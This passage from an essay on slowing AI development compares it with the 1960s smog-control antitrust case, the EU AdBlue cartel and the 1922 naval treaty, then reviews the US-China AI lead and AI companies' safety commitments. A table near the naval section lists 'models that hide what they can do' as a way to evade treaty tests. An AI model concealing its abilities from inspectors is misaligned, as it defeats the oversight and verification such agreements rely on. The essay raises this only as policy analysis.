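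The third alleged delay concerned exhaust controls, which were harder to build and dealt with a larger source of pollution. According to Time, the Justice Department accused the companies of telling California that installing these controls on 1966 models was technologically impossible.

### Four devices from outside the industry

California's rules made smog controls compulsory only after the state had approved at least two devices, so the requirement would not take effect if nobody offered the state a working device. An agreement among all the likely inventors could therefore have blocked the requirement without violating the regulation.

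But several parts and chemical companies were also working on exhaust controls. They didn't sell cars and stood to gain a large market if California made the devices compulsory. The state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board approved four of their devices on 17 June 1964. Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that cars sold in the state would need such a device from 1966.

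Eight weeks later, on 12 August, the four big carmakers told the board that they would meet the requirement on most of their 1966 models. The board's resolutions, which the California Air Resources Board has preserved, give the dates of the applications and approvals:

| Maker of the exhaust control | Applied | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Arvin and Universal Oil Products | February 1961 | June 1964 |
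| American Machine and Foundry, with Chromalloy | March 1961 | June 1964 |
| W. R. Grace and Norris-Thermador | May 1961 | June 1964 |
| Walker and American Cyanamid | September 1961 | June 1964 |
| Chrysler | July 1963 | November 1964 |
| Ford | September 1964 | July 1965 |
| General Motors | October 1964 | July 1965 |
| American Motors | October 1964 | July 1965 |

Ford, General Motors and American Motors applied within five months of the outsiders' success, which suggests that their engineers had not started from nothing. Chrysler had applied earlier, almost a year before the board approved anyone else's device, with a system that mostly adjusted the fuel mixture and spark timing. Its early application counts against the claim that exhaust controls were impossible on 1966 models, but it also suggests that at least one carmaker was not just waiting for the others.

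The outside suppliers gained very little. The carmakers used their own systems, and in September 1965 the board restricted its approval of all four outside devices. State law no longer required annual servicing, and the board doubted that without it the devices would still meet the standard after a year of ordinary driving. The one device approved for used cars also cost more than the $65 that the legislature allowed. A Los Angeles official said in 1966 that one supplier wanted some assurance about future legislation before investing millions of dollars in production. After this experience, suppliers would have had good reason not to try again, so they might not have been there to force the carmakers to move a second time, as they had in 1964.

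### A settlement without a trial

The carmakers settled the government's case on 29 October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the full text. The companies could no longer agree to delay installation, restrict publicity, appraise outsiders' patents jointly, exchange confidential research on the devices or share future patents on them. They had 120 days to withdraw from the 1955 cross-licence, and had to give anyone who asked a free licence to the patents it already covered.

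They also could not make joint statements to regulators about whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the regulator gave written permission. This was sensible, because a regulator that does not build cars has trouble judging a claim that something is impossible, and often learns the truth only when one company contradicts the others.

The decree included no fine, no finding of fact and no admission of guilt. A lawyer for General Motors said that the company had settled to free its experts to work on pollution, and Chrysler's lawyer called the related private lawsuits "utterly without merit". The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the decree the following March. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the Justice Department and the companies agreed in 1981 to end the bans on sharing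 confidential research and making joint statements, but the judge withdrew his approval because they had not followed the required procedure. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California then changed the decree, again without a trial.

The later lawsuits did not establish the facts either. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* relied on the cross-licence itself and conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay or a conspiracy against outside suppliers. In 1976 a federal appeals court dismissed the suits of 22 states and many other plaintiffs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

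No court decided whether the carmakers slowed the development of smog controls. The best evidence that they did comes from the events of 1964, which suggest a delay of about a year for exhaust controls. Some evidence also suggests that the companies could have tried harder. The federal Environmental Protection Agency reported in 1971 that their research had increased significantly since Congress tightened the law in 1970, and that laboratories had achieved lower emissions within six months.

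It is much harder to tell how much of the earlier slowness came from the agreement. Clean exhaust did not sell cars, so each company might have done little about it even without the agreement. The agreement probably mattered most when regulation was close, because one company that was ready early could then have shown that the others could have been ready too.

### The German diesel case

A more recent European case leaves less doubt about what the companies agreed. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated on part of the system that cleans diesel exhaust. The system injects a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so a car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

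The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how the companies coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances that cars could travel between refills. They also exchanged figures on how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. With similar tanks and ranges, no company could clean its exhaust much better than the others. Euronews (2021) reported that the agreement removed the threat of one company going beyond the legal minimum.

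The Commission fined the companies €875,189,000 on 8 July 2021. Volkswagen's share was about €500 million and BMW's about €375 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three settled, as the American companies had in 1969, but unlike the American companies they admitted taking part.

A typical cartel fixes prices or divides up customers, and these companies had done neither. The Commission relied on a clause in the EU treaty that also forbids competitors to limit technical development. Carmakers can compete on how clean their cars are as well as on price, and buyers lose a choice if the companies agree not to. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it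 had never brought such a case.

The Commission also treated the agreement as harmful by its nature. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that it therefore did not need to show that the companies had carried the agreement out. This defeated BMW's main defence. The company maintained in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the talks had no influence on its products and were meant to make refilling easier for customers.

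Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimated the damage with a model of the European car market from 2007 to 2018. They found that by breaking emissions rules together, the companies reduced the penalties they could expect. Carmakers and car buyers both gained, but the extra pollution reduced overall welfare by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. Even the lower figure is about 1.8 times the fine. The buyers' gain is a particular problem for anyone who hopes that customers will punish companies for neglecting safety, because most of the harm fell on people who had not bought the cars.

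Carmakers in Europe have also agreed to limit publicity. *Car industry settles competition law case*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes how manufacturers agreed not to compete in advertising the share of each car that could be recycled. Ten of them and two trade bodies agreed to pay more than £77 million. A secret agreement among competitors is fragile when the first member to confess goes free, and Mercedes-Benz escaped a penalty by reporting this one, as Daimler had done in the diesel case.

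### What companies can safely share

There is a good case for joint research. Companies that work separately may build the same instruments and repeat the same failed experiments. After the discovery that cars slowing down were a minor source of smog, for example, no carmaker needed to spend years rediscovering this. Free licences can also speed adoption, because every company can use an invention immediately without arguing about royalties. According to Time, the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together.

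Moving too quickly can also cause problems. California required many owners of used cars to install crankcase devices, and by 1964 the board had received more than 20,000 complaints about the 4 million devices in use. The legislature suspended the penalties for used cars the next year. A company that wanted more time to test its equipment may have been acting in good faith.

This defence justifies sharing results, but not agreeing on a common installation date. If one company has a device that works, making it wait saves nobody any research. The American decree made a similar distinction. The companies could still share basic research, testing methods and the test results of advanced prototypes, and license specific existing patents, but they had to compete in developing the devices themselves.

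The European Commission accepted a lot of cooperation between the German companies, including joint software for controlling the AdBlue dose, a standard filler neck and minimum quality requirements for parts. It accepted the minimum requirements partly on the grounds that each company remained free to set stricter ones. It also allowed the companies to prepare a common position on future laws, as long as they did not use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

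AI companies could follow the same approach by sharing safety findings and agreeing on minimum precautions, while leaving each company free to do more. If they instead agreed to introduce a safeguard only when everyone was ready, or not to advertise one model as safer than another, they would be doing what the carmakers were accused of.

Sharing inventions to slow AI is harder to reconcile with these rulings, because the sharing most likely to weaken the race covers future inventions, which the American decree prohibited. AI companies could try to share only methods that make models more capable and keep competing on safety. But a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a company could gain time by classifying it in whichever way suited the company. A regulator would then need its own experts, or a company outside the agreement,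 to tell it what was possible.

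## The Washington naval treaty of 1922 and the problem of China

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that stopped most construction of battleships for ten years. Some of these governments were planning for war against each other, whereas the biologists of 1974 and the American carmakers were colleagues or business competitors. The treaty is therefore a closer precedent for the hardest part of slowing AI, which is getting the United States and China to do it together.

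### Fleets that nobody could afford

Navies after the First World War measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Every navy could justify its building plans by pointing to the others. The US Congress had authorised sixteen capital ships in 1916. Japan planned a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, and by 1921 its navy took about a third of the national budget. Britain owed the United States large war debts but still ordered four battlecruisers that year, each bigger than any warship afloat.

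Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. He surprised the delegates by proposing an immediate ten-year halt to the building of capital ships and listing the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The list included 66 finished and unfinished ships, totaling about 1.9 million tons, and 30 of them were American.

Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to settle for 60, so Hughes held out. Japan accepted 60 per cent, but it kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted scrapped. The Americans and British also promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have found it much harder to fight near Japan.

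| | Capital ships kept at first | Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. A new capital ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and it could only replace a ship that was at least 20 years old. The US Navy had already launched the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete. It sank the ship as a target in 1924.

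### Why the treaty held at first

A battleship took around three years to build, in one of a few large shipyards, with armour and guns from a few specialised factories. The treaty had no inspectors, but its members had to report each new ship they began and its dimensions, and foreign naval attachés could often see whether a hull was on the slipway. In the repeated game, a rival would probably detect a defection within months, while the defector would wait years for any benefit.

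The treaty also saved every signatory money. Finance ministers wanted to spend less, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for all the ships it had authorised. A government therefore benefited from keeping its promise even before it considered what its rivals would do.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw an advantage in accepting a lower share than the United States. Without a limit, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by much more than five to three, so the treaty held back the richer country more.

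The halt was originally set to last ten years, but in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to extend it to the end of 1936. Britain was allowed to build two new battleships in the 1920s, and France and Italy could replace some old ones, but otherwise the powers built almost no capital ships for fifteen years.

### Where the competition went

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The British wanted many small cruisers to protect their trade routes, the Americans wanted fewer large ones, and France and Italy declined to take part. The London treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies in 1930, eight years after the Washington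 treaty limited battleships.

Aircraft carriers were a more important outlet. The treaty let countries convert some hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, and Japan turned a battlecruiser and a battleship into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Navies would have built carriers anyway, but the limit on battleships gave them another reason to learn to use carriers.

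Some ships also weighed more than their governments admitted, which was hard for other countries to detect even though they could easily count large ships. Japan declared its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, at least a thousand tons too low, and designed them so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which it did after the treaties had lapsed. The British found out that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

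Japan's withdrawal, rather than cheating of this kind, ended the agreement. Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio, and after 1930 they became more powerful than the officers who supported the treaties. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London terms, and the navy forced out pro-treaty admirals. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving. It laid down the battleship *Yamato* in 1937, at nearly twice the old size limit, and hid it so well that foreign navies badly underestimated it.

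Historians disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), argued that it worked because it came with a political settlement in the Pacific, and that later conferences failed because they bargained over ships without settling the underlying disputes. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), was more critical, arguing that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan, partly because the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed. Both views are compatible with the treaty's main achievement, which was to stop the race in battleships for longer than its negotiators had promised. The treaty couldn't make Japan content with its position.

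### Would China catch up?

Chinese AI developers are the outsiders that critics of a slowdown mention most often. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the Americans may lose their lead without making anyone safer.

Amodei accepts much of this argument. Under his own plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed down more, he thinks, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. He fears that those projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if they survived them, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

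David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", argues against slowing down. In June, he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September, he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

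Sacks also suspects the companies' motives. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. His suspicion is reasonable, but the dare fits badly with his argument about China, because a voluntary slowdown would give Chinese developers the same opportunity as a compulsory one.

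### How long is the lead?

Most published estimates compare closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, the gap between the two is a rough guide to how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

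Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, compared scores on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
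|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2026 | The United States and China | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | About 3 months |

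All of these estimates could be wrong about the lead that matters. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the comparison also changes with every release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and fell another 29 days behind by 3 December just because time passed. Bauschard also asks what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a small advantage on a test need not become a military one.

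The estimates still show how tight Amodei's limit is. If Chinese developers continue as before, American companies can gain no more time for safety work than their initial lead without falling behind. If the Americans are four months ahead and slow to half speed, the lead disappears after eight months. They make four months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain four months for safety work. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts sixteen months, but they still gain just four.

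Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but none of the estimates of the American lead over China is that long. Using up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, and in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states abandon safety when they are level.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the short American lead is a reason to seek an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

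Amodei disagrees, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Lifland's pause has the advantage of sending a clear signal, as Hughes's offer to scrap American ships did, but Hughes did not scrap those ships before the other countries agreed to scrap theirs.

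The catch-up argument is weaker if Chinese developers depend on American progress, because a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting that its models will trail for about ten years while it tries to catch up in chip production, and concentrating on applying AI. If American progress fell to half speed and Chinese progress fell to three-quarters speed as a result, China would take sixteen months to close a four-month lead, which would add eight months for safety work. It is hard to tell how strong this dependence is, and testing it with a slowdown would be risky.

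### Chips as a condition for slowing

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead. Companies train frontier models on very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few firms make the best chips or the machines that produce them. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export many of these products to China. A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips must train smaller models, run fewer experiments or wait.

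In his September essay, Amodei therefore called for stricter controls as well as a slowdown. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Remote access matters because a Chinese company that cannot import these chips can rent them in another country.

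The US government acted on remote access two months later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips need a licence from 19 November if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely. If that is right, controls could gain more time than the present lead provides.

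It is less certain whether the controls would keep working. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises an Anthropic paper from May for assuming that the next two years will decide the contest. If it takes ten years, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and the controls give it a strong reason to develop them.

They also make an agreement harder to reach. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese open-source models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has held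 back an international safety framework.

A longer American lead may itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage. In 1922, by contrast, the United States made Japan feel safer by giving up the right to fortify islands near Japan.

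The United States could use its controls as leverage for a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Japan's experience partly supports this. Japan accepted third place for fourteen years because the alternative looked worse, but the officers who wanted to end the ratio eventually won.

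### A ladder of agreements

The third step of Amodei's plan, after outside evaluators and coordination among democracies, is coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
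- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety.

An agreement to stop AI models from helping to make weapons would be the easiest to reach and also the easiest to check, at least for public models, because anyone can test whether a released model will help. Checking a limit on the speed of AI development would require access to research inside a rival's companies. Yet Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, says in the Council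 on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that an AI deal with China is "extremely unlikely today" but that Washington could make one more likely. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could do without trust if they agreed on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The naval powers did not trust each other either, and their treaty survived for years because they could see most of what mattered.

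The two governments have at least started talking about AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists AI among the topics of President Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Afterwards the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

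The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reported that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

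An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but neither government has announced a limit on computing power, training or the speed of progress. The 1922 treaty, by contrast, listed by name the capital ships each country could keep.

### What could an AI treaty count?

People who want a slowdown have often left this open. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that a letter signed by people who build frontier models asked the US government to support international pacing but did not define how pacing would work. Several things could serve as AI's equivalent of tonnage, and each leaves room for competition elsewhere:

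| What a treaty might limit | How rivals could check | Where competition might move |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Makers' sales records, inspections | More powerful chips, better use of each one |
| Size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Many smaller sites linked together |
| Computing power used to train a model | Records from the chips or the data centre | Better training methods, more computing power when the model answers |
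| Public releases | Announcements | Use of stronger models inside the company |
| Speed of improvement | Tests run by inspectors | Abilities the tests miss, models that hide what they can do |

Chips are probably the closest match to battleships, because they are physical, expensive and made in few factories. But better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same chips, and people can share a method in conversation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. This would close a gap like the one the Washington treaty left for cruisers, but researchers' ideas are much harder to monitor than cruisers.

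AI companies could also break an agreement much faster than a navy could, because they can move chips from serving customers to training a new model almost immediately, whereas a country that cheated in 1925 needed years to finish a battleship. A treaty that limited only training would leave every large data centre ready to switch to training, much as the *Mogami* cruisers were ready for bigger guns. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways for each country to check the other's compliance, some of which do not need the other's cooperation.

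Small violations of an AI agreement might also matter more than they did under the naval treaty. A cruiser that was a tenth over the treaty's weight limit did not change the balance between two fleets. Using a tenth more computing power than allowed probably wouldn't matter much in ordinary AI development either, but it could if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a decisive one.

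The naval powers also had a financial reason to end their race, which mostly doesn't apply to AI. Taxpayers paid for battleships, which earned nothing. Private investors pay for much of AI development and expect a profit, so neither government would save much by limiting it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that money and physical resources were the only constraints on the AI races between companies and between the superpowers.

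Public opinion may give American politicians a different reason to want relief from the AI race. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Berkowitz saw no similar alarm in China in September.

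## What AI companies promised before the summer of 2026

AI companies had been making public promises about safety for eight years before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. They mostly wrote their own promises and each decided for itself whether it had kept them, whereas the naval powers bargained over a single text and could count each other's ships.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

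OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it published its Charter in April 2018. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it.

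A promise to join the leader may be the strongest one a company can make against racing. A company that joins shares in the leader's success, which removes most of what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity, and the leader has one fewer rival.

The trigger is much weaker. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave only a "typical" condition, that the other project has a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. It named no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would have to conclude that it was losing and that the winner deserved its help. Few companies in a close race are likely to believe either. The clause also works best if there is only one leader. If OpenAI had stood aside for Anthropic in early 2026, Google could have kept racing.

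The promise soon conflicted with OpenAI's need for money, according to a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. When OpenAI negotiated a large investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei, who worked there, put the clause at the top of a list of safety demands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to it. Amodei then discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which could have stopped OpenAI from joining forces with another project. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman says he does not remember the confrontation that followed. The quarrel, which was partly about the promise not to race, contributed to Amodei's decision to leave in 2020 and co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

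The clause survived OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, at least on paper. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the clause as still binding. That seems generous, because a duty to publish a principle is weaker than a duty to act on it, and a court would struggle to enforce case-by-case agreements that nobody has written.

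Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, the new list he set out in April. Euronews took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the old promise, but it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. By September, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) was asking it to confirm that the commitment still stood.

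Sharing the profits is another way to make winning matter less. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company earning $2 trillion a year would give away $209 billion. Such a promise costs almost nothing to make today, but the company would have to keep it after becoming extraordinarily powerful. The promise would also do little to reassure a company that races because it fears what a rival would do with AI. OpenAI had a related arrangement, a cap on shareholders' returns, until its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*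 presented the cap as a way to weaken the incentive to take dangerous risks for profit.

### Principles and a letter

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in January 2017 adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was among those who signed. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. It is so general that it is difficult to say what would violate it, whereas the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left with a list of experiments and the precautions for each.

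The Future of Life Institute, the charity that organised the 2017 meeting, made a far more specific request on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

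No frontier developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. It released the model in December and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

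Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, though Google was training a stronger one. Anyone watching only public releases might have thought that the laboratories had paused.

Like the 2023 letter, the biologists' letter of 1974 had no legal force, but the biologists who wrote it did the experiments themselves and had stopped. Most signatories of the 2023 letter did not run a frontier laboratory, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. In May 2023, all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to any action.

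### Promises made to governments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Many of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and none limited how fast a company could develop such models.

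Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum supports safety research and publishes advice on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The American carmakers could continue similar cooperation after their settlement. Such cooperation can make a given model safer, but the members have not used the forum to agree on a slower pace of development.

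Sixteen companies made stricter commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish its approach before a summit in Paris the following February. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

Each signatory set its own thresholds, so a company that wanted to keep going could choose a high one. The Seoul commitments still went further than the White House ones because they included a promise to stop. They also covered companies outside the United States, including Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of Zhipu's strongest Chinese rivals, did not sign.

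### When a company would stop

The companies put their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to have matching safeguards in place once a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

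OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. All three companies also described how a rival's behaviour might change what they did, Google DeepMind most clearly in its February 2025 revision:

| Framework | When the company would stop or wait | What a rival could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pauses training if safeguards fall behind | Could loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
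| Anthropic, 2024 | Does not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Holds back general release until it judges the safety case adequate | Might not adopt some measures unless others did |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Holds back release at "High" ability until safeguards are sufficient; halts development at "Critical" ability until it has specified safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
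| Anthropic, 2026 | Delays if it is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures | Makes no promise to delay if a close rival lacks them |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model had a "Critical" ability, the company would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. One such ability is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI would recognise, for example, if a model let it make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

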